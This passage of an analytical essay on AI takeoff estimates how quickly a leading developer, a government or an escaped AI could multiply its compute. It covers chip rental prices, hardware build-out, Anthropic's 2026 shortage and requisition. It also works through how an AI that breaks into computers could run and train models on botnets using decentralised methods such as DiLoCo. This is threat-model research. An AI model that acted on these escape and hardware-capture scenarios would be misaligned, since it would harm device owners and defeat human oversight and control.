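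The steepness does not depend on the captured machines making the AI better at hacking. If they do make it better, each success also improves its odds at the next centre, although that centre is harder to enter. Sotala did not include this feedback in his estimate of how many computers a digital mind could steal, because he took the best human malware authors as the limit.

Another participant raised an objection that they thought Christiano had made in an interview. Slightly less advanced AIs would already have broken into the systems that were easiest to attack, so a more advanced AI would find few easy targets to start with before moving on to harder ones. The participant noted that this would not apply if one AI had already jumped far ahead of the rest. But then something other than hacking must explain the jump, or the argument is circular.

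The objection is persuasive if earlier break-ins lead owners to fix their systems, but less so if owners just throw the attackers off a few machines and leave the flaws in place. A threshold could still exist in either case, but many failed attempts would probably come before a successful one. The participant also suggested that some AIs might be much less cautious than people and gamble on plans with poor odds. Their failures could serve as warnings, but an AI might also try something catastrophic before it was likely to succeed. A further question in the thread was whether an AI could take a second centre before the owners of the first noticed and shut it down. The calculation above does not include this race, which would lower the odds further.

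### When the leaders already hold much of the hardware

A newer argument for the gradual case relies less on economic theory. The leading developers now use so much compute that even if one of them suddenly acquired everyone else's, it could not multiply its own by much. The earlier-systems argument predicted something similar. People have filled data centres with AI chips without waiting for an AI that could improve itself, and successive models have increased demand for more.

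OpenAI is the clearest example of how ordinary purchases can leave less for a sudden acquisition to add. At the end of 2025 it had between 10% and 15% of the world's AI computing power, so taking all the rest would have increased its compute at most seven- to tenfold. If it tripled its compute in each of the next two years while the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, its share would rise to between 14% and 22%, and the largest possible jump would fall to between 4.6-fold and 6.9-fold. OpenAI may not keep growing faster than the world's stock, but the largest possible jump will keep shrinking while it does.

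The limit is somewhat looser for research, which used only about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. If OpenAI had taken all the world's AI chips and used them only for research, it could have increased its research compute by about 13 to 20 times. As part of that increase, it could have doubled its research compute without any outside chips by cutting off its own customers.

The low ceiling might not last either. A government ban on large training runs could create a new overhang if factories kept making chips, and a sudden advance in computing technology could have a similar effect. The ceiling also does not restrain an escaped AI or a thief starting with almost no compute, so the newer argument is good evidence against a thousandfold jump only for a leading developer.

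The two sides disagree about several matters of fact:

- How much hardware could a project buy or rent at short notice, and how far would prices rise as it did so?
- Could the leading project keep a better design secret long enough to benefit from it?
- Would each AI system be only slightly better than the last, or could a breakthrough put one far ahead?
- Could an AI make good use of the scattered machines that are easiest to capture?
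- Would captured machines help an AI to capture more before their owners shut it out?
- How much faster would an AI improve itself if it had more compute?

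## How much compute could be bought, rented or given, and how quickly

Hanson, Shulman and Yudkowsky debated whether a leading AI project could gain a large advantage by renting hardware, but they did not estimate how much it could get. Better figures are now available from cloud companies, which quote hourly prices for AI chips, and from Epoch AI, which estimates how many chips exist and who uses them. These figures give a rough idea of how much computing power a given sum could rent and how long a large customer would have to wait for it.

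### The world's AI chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s. Not all of these were running, because buyers need time to install them. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

The total roughly tripled during 2025. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, gives a similar rate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026) quotes a slightly slower forecast from July, that the number of AI chips in data centres will double about every nine months, which is 2.5-fold growth a year. If the computing power in operation has grown 2.5- to 3-fold a year since the end of 2025, it reached about 37 to 44 million H100-equivalents by the end of November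 2026. This is only an extrapolation, and the estimates for individual developers stop at December 2025, so the comparisons below mostly use the end-2025 total of 16 million.

AI compute has grown roughly as fast as some forecasters expected. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected 2.25-fold growth a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. This rate implies about 18 million at the end of 2025.

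Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents. Microsoft owned just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million, according to Epoch AI figures reported by longform.social. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner, so a chip that OpenAI rents from Microsoft counts as Microsoft's.

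The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute, owned or rented, each leading developer used. SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI, which SpaceX has bought. The last column divides 16 million by each developer's compute to give the largest factor by which the developer could have increased its compute if it had taken over every other AI chip in operation.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million | Largest possible jump |
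| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 9-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 10-fold |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 13-fold |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 16-fold |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 26-fold |

If only 12 million were in operation, each of these jumps would be a quarter smaller. The jumps may also shrink over time, because an AI company that already holds more of the world's compute has less left to acquire. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total each year. Within five years they hold about 80%.

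These limits are too high to constrain smaller projects. In theory, a laboratory with 1,000 H100s could increase its compute 16,000-fold, and an AI running on two ordinary servers with eight H100s each could increase its compute a millionfold.

New chips are another possible source of compute. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives figures for the last quarter of 2025 that add up to about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 350,000 a week. Nvidia supplied nearly two-thirds of the total. Even if OpenAI had received every new AI chip in the world, it would have needed about five weeks to double its compute, plus time to install the chips.

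### What an hour on a chip costs

In late November 2026, an hour on an H100 cost about $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The newer B200 and B300 cost $9.52 and $10.85. An H200, which does arithmetic no faster than an H100 but has more memory, cost $6.88. Customers probably paid the difference for the memory, which limits how large a model a chip can hold and often how fast the model runs.

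Reported rental prices also vary. In mid-October, customers paid an average of $2.74 an hour for an H100 in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, has charged $4.50 since 1 October for an H100 without a long contract. This was the company's second increase in three months, and customers who reserve large clusters for several months can get a discount, according to Gopal and Jayaprakash's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*.

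Between January and early autumn, the price of renting a chip rose by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 became more expensive to rent. Hardware normally gets cheaper to rent as it ages, so this is good evidence that few usable chips were idle.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November that cloud companies were using all the computing hardware Nvidia had supplied to them, according to IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*, a Chinese news report. Nvidia benefits if investors believe this. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centres typically draw only 60% to 80% of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Both could be right if customers have rented nearly all the chips but do not keep them constantly busy. A new customer could not rent that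 idle time, but an owner or existing tenant might use some of it by scheduling work better. If computing output is proportional to power use, even perfect scheduling would increase output by only 25% to 67%.

### What three budgets would rent

The next table shows how many chips each budget would rent for a month of 730 hours if the price did not change.

| Budget | H100s at $2.95 an hour | H100s at Nebius's $4.50 | B200s at $9.52 |
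| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | 460 | 300 | 140 |
| $100 million | 46,000 | 30,000 | 14,000 |
| $10 billion | 4.6 million | 3.0 million | 1.4 million |

The $1 million row is realistic, because a few hundred GPUs is a small order, and a customer can rent them by the hour or split the order among several companies. An AI running on two servers could increase its compute about 20- to 30-fold (counting a B200 as 2.3 H100s), but it would still have only about 0.003% of the world's AI compute.

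At $100 million, the customer would probably start to affect prices. Musk said in late November that rents were falling for deployments of up to roughly 5,000 GPUs and rising for some large, tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk's company rents out GPUs, so he has an interest in making demand look strong. But if the 5,000-GPU threshold is about right, prices start to rise for orders somewhere between $11 million a month, the rent for 5,000 H100s, and $35 million a month, the rent for 5,000 B200s.

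A customer with $100 million could rent many small clusters instead of a large one, which would work for running separate copies of a finished model but much less well for training. The customer might also wait for a large block to become free. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026), a Vietnamese report, cites a note from the research firm SemiAnalysis that SpaceX was offering about 50,000 H200s for early 2027 at about $5 an hour each. At that price, $100 million would rent about 27,000 of them for a month. A laboratory that began with 1,000 H100s and rented everything in the H100 or B200 column at market prices would increase its computing power 34- to 47-fold, though this would probably take weeks or months to arrange.

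The market could not fill the $10 billion order in the table at these prices. It would take 4.6 million H100s, which together have more computing power than all the AI chips delivered worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $4.2 billion a month. For a developer with as much compute as OpenAI, even the full order would increase the total only three- to fourfold.

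A large new customer would push up the price until enough other customers gave up their chips. Suppose 40 million H100-equivalents are in operation and the new customer wants 4 million. If other customers cut their use by 1% for every 2% rise in price, the price would rise by only about 20%. But this assumes every chip is available. If long contracts tie up 90% of them, the new customer would need all the rest, and the price could rise many times over. Price indices track the cost of an hour but not the number of hours on offer, so they don't show which case is more realistic.

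The market may have loosened slightly by the end of November. SpaceX cut its prices for small, short-term rentals of B200s and B300s from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to the SemiAnalysis note. Waters (2026), in *The Pump Before the Dump*, reads this as a sign of weak demand. New Street Research, another analyst firm, thinks SpaceX was only bringing small customers' prices into line with what large customers already paid. Even at $10 an hour, $10 billion would rent at most 1.4 million chips for a month, and the price cut was for small clusters.

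### When rented compute pays for itself

An AI would not need the $10 billion at the start if it earned more from rented chips than it paid for them. If an hour on a chip costs *p* in rent and brings in *r* in income, and the AI spends all its income on rent, its compute multiplies by *r*/*p* each time its customers pay.

Suppose an AI rents 16 H100s for about $8,000 a week and tries to expand to 50,000. If each hour of computing earns twice its rent, the AI needs 12 rounds of payment to get there. If each hour earns only 10% more than its rent, it needs 85. With weekly payments, the expansion would take 12 weeks at the higher margin and about 20 months at the lower. With monthly payments, it would take one year or seven years. An AI with a very profitable service might therefore grow quickly, but not within days unless its customers also paid within hours and it could find many of them immediately.

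Yudkowsky's example in *Hard takeoff* has a stricter condition, because the AI uses half of its rented compute to earn the rent on all of it. Each hour of paid work must then earn at least twice its rent to keep the AI at the same size. If it earned three times its rent, the AI would grow by half each round and need 20 rounds to get from 16 chips to 50,000. This is another form of Hanson's opportunity cost, since the AI gives up the income it could have earned from the compute it uses for its own research.

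As with Shulman's emulation project, the growth stops when the AI's own buying and selling bring *p* and *r* together. Competitors can also push *r* down. AI companies charge by the token, a short fragment of text, and Kress told investors that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May. An H100 that earned $6 an hour in May would earn about $2.40 an hour in November if it produced the same number of tokens, which is less than the $2.95 rent. The AI could stay profitable by writing software that produced more tokens an hour or by selling something less common than text.

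Growth can stop even while *r* is well above *p*, because no one has more chips to rent out. The AI would then have to wait for new hardware.

### How long new hardware takes

The wait is shortest for chips that have already been made. CoreWeave, another company that rents out GPUs, said in May 2025 that it began earning income from hardware about three months after delivery. By late 2025, this was down to "within weeks". But CoreWeave already had buildings with power and cooling.

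Building new data centers takes much longer. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the large sites Epoch AI tracks take between just over one year and about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says the largest have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. Besides land, a site needs a large grid connection, permits and a builder who can get the equipment. A company can save time by taking over projects that already have these.

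Chip production is also hard to speed up. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects AI data-centre capacity to grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370 gigawatts by 2031. It estimates that the machines that print the finest chip patterns could in theory support more than twice as much, but other parts of the supply chain, including high-bandwidth memory, will be bottlenecks. Manufacturers attach this memory directly to the processor in an AI chip, so a shortage limits how many chips they can finish, and a new memory factory takes years to build. Ordinary server memory also became scarcer in 2026, and Nebius raised its memory price by 41%, about twice the increase for its GPUs.

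Building is also far more expensive than renting for a month. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, $10 billion pays for a fifth of a gigawatt, or about a tenth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. So Miller was right that a buyer gets far more compute for its money by renting for a short time, but only if someone has that much to rent out.

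This new hardware could help an AI within days only if it was already or almost installed. Over a year or more, new sites matter a great deal, but competitors can order them too.

### Anthropic's shortage in 2026

Anthropic's experience in 2026 is the best recent test of how quickly a company can turn money into compute. According to Clubic's *"It surprised us"* (2026), Amodei said that revenue and usage had grown in the first quarter at a rate of about 80-fold a year, while the company had planned capacity for tenfold growth. Parekh's *AI* quotes a New York Times report in which Amodei said that rapid growth had greatly increased the company's need for computing power.

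If demand grows eightyfold in a year, it triples every quarter, while the tenfold growth Anthropic had planned for would multiply it by about 1.8 each quarter. Demand would be about 1.7 times the planned level after one quarter and about 2.8 times after two. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that by April, paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. It adds that AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how much they will need, and that buying too much cuts into their profits.

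Anthropic was earning enough to meet the break-even condition, but its customers still had to wait. By the end of the first quarter its revenue was running at about $30 billion a year, or $7.5 billion a quarter, and by May at more than $47 billion a year, or nearly $12 billion a quarter. Its spending on compute reportedly doubled from around $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. It was therefore earning roughly $1.25 to $2 for each dollar it spent on compute, even though some of that compute went to research.

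The doubling in spending is the best measure of how quickly Anthropic could expand. Its compute may have grown somewhat less than its spending, since rental prices also rose. In April it signed expansion deals with Amazon and Google and began renting from CoreWeave. Then it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 was already built, and it alone equalled about a quarter of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

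Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may have paid a large premium. If the whole $15 billion were for Colossus 1, it would come to about $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent, nearly twice the November hourly price of an H100. The true figure is lower because the payment also covers part of Colossus 2.

The rest of the compute took longer. According to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026), Anthropic was due to start paying SpaceX the full $3.1 billion a month in December 2026, once SpaceX had delivered everything in the contract. That was about seven months after news of the first deal. Amazon aimed to bring a gigawatt of its own Trainium chips online for Anthropic during 2026.

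The slowest part was a construction plan that Anthropic had announced in November 2025, before the shortage. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs, which Anthropic would lease for five years. The investors are paying in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and expect to have paid around $24 billion by summer 2027. Other lenders provided about $15.2 billion for five data centres with a combined 1.43 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. So a large part of the hardware will arrive more than a year and a half after the announcement, long after investors agreed to pay for it.

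Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers. The Anthropic deals support this, but they depended on help that an unknown borrower would not have. Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on most of that debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without the promise, partly because the lenders without Broadcom's protection would also be repaid last. Smaller companies may face much higher rates. Waters reports that CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 were yielding about 18% in November 2026. An AI that asked for billions without a company behind it would probably do worse still.

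Anthropic's case is evidence that a leading developer could not multiply its compute tenfold in a few days by ordinary purchase. It is weaker evidence about a developer that expected an intelligence explosion, because Anthropic had to worry about its profits, while such a developer might offer ten times the market rent and persuade other companies to give up chips they were using. Contracts could still delay the transfer. From early 2027, Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX allows cancellation with 90 days' notice, so even a very large cluster might become available to a new tenant in about three months without a breach of contract. A landlord might move faster if the new tenant paid enough to compensate the old one.

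### Chips a developer could reassign

A developer can switch its own chips to new work faster than it can get more chips, because switching them mostly means loading different software.

Developers already limit how much compute customers get by capping usage on monthly plans, sending easy questions to cheaper models and making a smaller model the default, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. OpenAI could use these methods to free some of its chips without cutting anyone off. It split its compute evenly between research and customers in 2025, so moving a fifth of the customers' share to research would have given research 20% more. Research received a larger share in 2024. However, revenue from customers pays for the chips, so a developer would need a good reason to restrict service for long.

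Google and Meta could give their AI laboratories more compute because they own chips that do other work. Google had around 4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, and DeepMind used about 1.6 million. Giving DeepMind all of them would have increased its compute about 2.5-fold. But about half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic, and some of the rest runs products such as search. If Google kept these services running, the increase would be much smaller.

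Meta is a partial example of such a transfer. In mid-2025, outside analysts thought the company divided its AI compute about evenly between advanced AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Later that year Mark Zuckerberg promised Meta Superintelligence Labs "industry-leading levels of compute", and Epoch AI thinks it plausible that advanced AI's share has since grown significantly. If the lab had received all the compute Meta owned at the end of 2025, its compute would have increased about 2.3-fold, but this would have harmed the advertising business that helps pay for it.

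A developer might also let another developer use its chips. In 2026, xAI rented out Colossus 1, a data centre with about half as much compute as xAI had used at the end of 2025. It did so for money and while expanding Colossus 2, but the deal is still good evidence that the use of a whole data centre can pass between rivals when one of them needs it more.

Another possible source is the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. OpenAI does not control these chips and would need Microsoft's consent to use them. Epoch AI estimates that counting them would add about 25% to OpenAI's compute, and 50% at most.

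### What governments could provide

Governments own some powerful computers, but these are small compared with the AI industry's. El Capitan, a US government supercomputer built mainly for nuclear-weapons research, has about 44,000 accelerators, each roughly as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic. That is around 0.3% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Access to it would greatly increase a small laboratory's compute but would add only about 2.5% to OpenAI's.

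Shulman's suggestion that a government could hand over a country's server farms therefore depends on private data centres. The five large American owners had about 11 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, if their share of running chips matched their share of all chips sold. If the US government had given all of these to OpenAI, the company's compute would have increased about 6.5- to 7.5-fold, depending on how much compute it already rented from these owners. A government project starting with 1,000 H100s could have increased its compute 11,000-fold.

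Governments have used emergency powers to redirect private industry, as when the US government ordered General Motors to make ventilators in March 2020 under the Defense Production Act of 1950. There is no well-known case of a government requisitioning private AI data centres for an AI project, so any estimate of how long it would take is a guess. An order might take a day to write. Engineers would then have to clear the existing work, move the AI's weights and adapt the software, since Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs need different code. An AI that was very good at programming could help adapt the software faster. The government would also have to decide which hospitals, banks and other cloud customers could keep their service.

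A government could requisition only the machines within its power. China has far less domestic AI compute than the United States. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle for 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia. The Chinese government could put pressure on Tencent, but it could not simply seize those machines.

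Governments can also keep a project from getting compute it can afford. US export controls bar the sale of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, and in October 2026 a B300 rack that cost about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold there for $2.8 million. In November, Nvidia reportedly told its cloud partners to provide at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, was discussing clusters of 8,000 or more Nvidia Blackwell GPUs (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) in Europe. A source told CNBC that under one proposal, Moonshot would pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer.

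## What scattered computers could run

An AI that broke into computers, like the one in *Hard takeoff*, would start with those with the weakest defences. Most of these are home computers and household devices with slow connections. The AI might not be able to do much with them, even if it could capture them as easily as the most successful criminals have.

### Botnets and volunteers

The FBI's director called 911 S5 "likely the world's largest botnet ever" when police dismantled it in May 2024. Its operators allegedly infected millions of home Windows computers between 2014 and 2022, partly by bundling malware with pirated software, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation*. The computers were associated with more than 19 million internet addresses but probably numbered far fewer, since an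 internet provider may give the same home several addresses over the years.

Some newer botnets consist mostly of household devices such as webcams, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers, including four that Tsvetkova (2026) describes in *US says it disrupted botnets that infected over 3 million devices worldwide*. A router can help flood a website with traffic, but it usually has less than a gigabyte of memory and no GPU, so it is almost useless for running a language model.

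Folding@home is a better guide than 911 S5 to how much scattered machines could compute, because criminals mostly sold the use of 911 S5's internet addresses. In early 2020, Folding@home grew from about 30,000 devices to over a million in less than three months, as people looked for a way to help against COVID-19. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, estimated its peak at about 10¹⁸ operations a second, from 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores. They counted only devices that took part within a three-day window, and they assumed slow hardware. The project claimed 2.4 × 10¹⁸, according to Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer* (2020). Shilov (2020), in *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale*, explains that the project's running total included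 any device that had returned work in the previous 50 days.

An H100 can do nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Folding@home used mainly 32-bit numbers, and many of its GPUs had no circuits for speeding up low-precision work. If its GPUs were no faster at 8 bits than at 32, the whole network could do only as much 8-bit work as about 500 to 1,200 H100s. This estimate is somewhat low for the best cards of 2020, which did have such circuits. Even 500 H100s would rent for about $1.1 million a month at November 2026 prices.

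Home graphics cards have improved much since then. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has about a third of an H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. A modern botnet's computing power would therefore depend mostly on how many of its computers have such a card. The table assumes a botnet of three million home computers, each with four processor cores as fast as those of a 2013 Intel desktop chip.

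| Network | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- |
| Folding@home in 2020 | 500–1,200 |
| Three million home computers, processors only | 280 |
| The same, if 1% have an RTX 4090 | 10,000 |
| The same, if 5% have an RTX 4090 | 50,000 |

The 5% figure is probably too high, since the card cost about $1,600 at launch and most gamers have cheaper ones. The computers would also be off or busy for part of the day. But even at 1%, an AI that had escaped onto two servers with eight H100s each could increase its compute about 600-fold. The same botnet would have added about 0.6% to OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025.

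It would also take time to assemble. 911 S5's operators had eight years, and Folding@home had a pandemic and a million willing volunteers.

### Running a finished model at home

Whether a machine can run a model at all depends mostly on memory. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes if each weight is a 16-bit number. Rounding the weights to 4 bits reduces this to 13.5 gigabytes, usually with a small loss of quality. The smaller version fits on an RTX 4090, which has 24 gigabytes of memory, and leaves room for the text the model is working on.

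The card's speed depends on how quickly it can read the weights. A language model writes one token at a time, and an ordinary model uses all its weights for each token. An RTX 4090 can read about 1,000 gigabytes a second, enough to produce up to 75 tokens a second with this model. That is several times faster than most people read. A home computer without a good graphics card might read 50 gigabytes a second from its main memory and produce fewer than four tokens a second. It would need at least 16 gigabytes of memory, and the model would leave almost none of that for the computer's owner.

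Separate copies don't need to synchronise with each other, so they could work like Folding@home's computers, which contacted the project's servers only at the beginning and end of a task that took from tens of minutes to a few days. A botnet with 30,000 suitable cards could run 30,000 copies of the 27-billion-parameter model, each on its own problem. Downloading the model to a machine would take about nine minutes at 200 megabits a second, and machines that already had it could pass it on to others.

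A model with a trillion parameters is a much worse fit. At 4 bits per weight, its weights take up 500 gigabytes, which would require at least 21 RTX 4090s, or perhaps 25 with working memory. Each card would hold a few of the model's layers, run them, and send the result to the next card, until the last card chose a token. The whole sequence would then have to repeat for the next token, because calculating each token requires the ones before it.

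Over the internet, sending messages between computers would take up most of the time. If a message takes 40 milliseconds to get from one home to another, the 25 transfers needed for each token take a second, so the model could write at most one token a second. At that rate, 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take nearly three hours. Eight H100s in one server can read about 27,000 gigabytes a second, enough to produce more than 50 tokens a second even if the model uses every weight for each token. They could finish the same reasoning in about three minutes.

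More bandwidth would not help much, because the messages are small. If each card passes on 7,000 16-bit numbers per token, sending them takes about two milliseconds on a 50-megabit-per-second upload connection. The chain could therefore work on hundreds of separate conversations at once, with each card calculating part of one while messages from others were in transit. The AI could also use a small model to guess several tokens ahead and have the large model check them all in one pass. If the large model accepted four tokens per pass, the chain would produce four tokens a second instead of one.

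Chains are also fragile. If each computer has a 5% chance of being switched off in a given hour, a chain of 25 has only a 28% chance of staying intact for that hour. Without spares, 30,000 cards would make 1,200 chains, but the AI would need spare machines with the same layers, so it could run fewer copies than that.

### Exchanging updates less often

Training over home connections is harder. Suppose many computers train copies of the 27-billion-parameter model and exchange their updates as 16-bit numbers. Each update is 54 gigabytes, and sending it over a 50-megabit upload takes 2.4 hours. If the run needs 100,000 updates and the computers exchange every one, uploading alone will take 27 years.

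DiLoCo, a method that Google researchers introduced in 2023, makes the exchanges much less frequent. Each site starts with the same weights, *θ*, and trains on its own data for a fixed number of steps without contacting the others. It then sends the difference between *θ* and its new weights. The system averages these differences and uses the result to update *θ*, with some momentum from earlier rounds. Every site then starts again from the new *θ*. With 500 steps between exchanges, uploading takes 20 days instead of 27 years.

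A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the weights in pieces while the chips continue to calculate, so they spend less time waiting. Decoupled DiLoCo also stops sites from waiting for each other. A central program combines the updates that have arrived and gives more weight to those from sites that have processed more data. Google DeepMind (2026) found that models trained this way did as well on benchmarks as conventionally trained ones.

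This flexibility matters a great deal when machines fail often. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, so that one failed every 13 seconds. A single group that had to stop and regroup after each failure spent only 40% of its time on useful work, compared with 86% for sixteen independent groups. A botnet would lose machines even more often. If the owners of 30,000 gaming computers each switched theirs off once a day, the AI would lose one every three seconds.

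Developers can also shrink the updates. SparseLoCo sends only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, rounded to 2 bits each, and saves the rest to add to later updates. With labels showing where each number belongs, an update for the 27-billion-parameter model is about 0.74 gigabytes and takes two minutes to upload at 50 megabits a second.

But none of these methods solves the memory problem. Training needs far more memory than inference because the computer must also store the gradients (the calculated directions of change) and the optimiser's running averages. With a common setup that uses 16 bytes per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 430 gigabytes. An eight-H100 server with 640 gigabytes can train a full copy, but a gaming card with 24 gigabytes can't.

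Adding sites also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI reports that using DiLoCo across eight sites instead of one affects the finished model about as much as cutting compute by a third. If every further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, a run with 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a centralised one. This is a long extrapolation, and newer methods may do better.

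### The largest decentralised runs

The best results so far come from servers in different places. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used SparseLoCo to train a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could join, but each participant was expected to have at least eight B200s, which are found in data centres rather than homes. An average of 17 participants contributed to each round, with a limit of 20. Participants computed for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time.

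The 70-second figure is hard to reconcile with the stated limits of 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At the reported level of compression, each update would be about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits a second would take ten minutes. The limits may have applied to each GPU separately. If they applied to the whole server, the GPUs would have been busy only about two-thirds of the time.

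Covenant-72B scored 67% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets about 25%. This is slightly better than Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, released in 2023. Earlier decentralised models did much worse. INTELLECT-1 scored 33%, and a 2025 checkpoint of Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model by Nous Research, scored 24%.

The training run most relevant to a botnet is that of Pluralis-8B, which Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained partly on home computers and describe in *Agora*. They divided the model into seven stages so that a home GPU had to hold only one. The machines would normally have had to send each other far too much data, but the model's design let them compress the results they passed between stages about a hundredfold. Machines holding the same stage exchanged only a small random sample of their weights at a time, in the background. If a machine failed, the system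 sent its work to another machine holding the same stage.

| Run | Parameters | Sites | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14, with 112 H100s | Chips busy 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20, each with at least eight B200s | Chips busy 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, plus Pluralis's own | 63% as many tokens per unit of compute as on H100s in a data centre |

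Pluralis-8B is good evidence that unreliable home machines can train a useful model together. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, with one leaving about every 95 minutes. In smaller experiments, training tolerated a tenfold difference in speed between machines and got worse only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the exchanges.

However, conditions were much better than they would be on a botnet. The contributors were willing, and Pluralis could turn away machines that were too slow. It required 200 megabits a second and a round-trip delay of at most 80 milliseconds, while Epoch AI estimates that typical home uploads run at about 60 megabits a second. Pluralis also ran the model's first and last stages entirely on its own machines and kept four more for each stage in between.

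The run was also small, using about 3 × 10²² operations. One of the largest data centres of late 2025 could in theory have done that many in less than two minutes, and could have trained Covenant-72B in about 26 minutes.

### Training a successor

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest models had used about a thousand times as much compute as the largest decentralised ones, which implies that the largest models used roughly 6 × 10²⁶ operations. A botnet with 50,000 H100-equivalents would need about a year to do that much training if it ran day and night at 30% of peak speed and also lost as much efficiency as Pluralis-8B did. If it also suffered the sixfold loss from having so many sites, it would need six years. With only 10,000 H100-equivalents, these times would be five and thirty years.

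Epoch AI is more optimistic about what volunteers could do. It calculates that a network like Folding@home at its peak could do 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, about as many as it took to train GPT-4. But this assumes that every card runs at full speed and that nothing is lost in communication. The sixfold loss alone would reduce the useful total to about 3.5 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI expects the technical problems to be solvable, but doubts that decentralised projects will match the compute of the leading developers this decade. The compute used in the largest decentralised runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading developers.

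An AI could improve an existing model by reinforcement learning instead of training a successor from scratch. In this method, the model attempts many problems and a program adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Most of the computation is running the model, which separate machines can do even if their copies are a few updates out of date. Prime Intellect used this method in 2025 for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 machines contributed, and generating attempts used four times as much compute as adjusting the weights.

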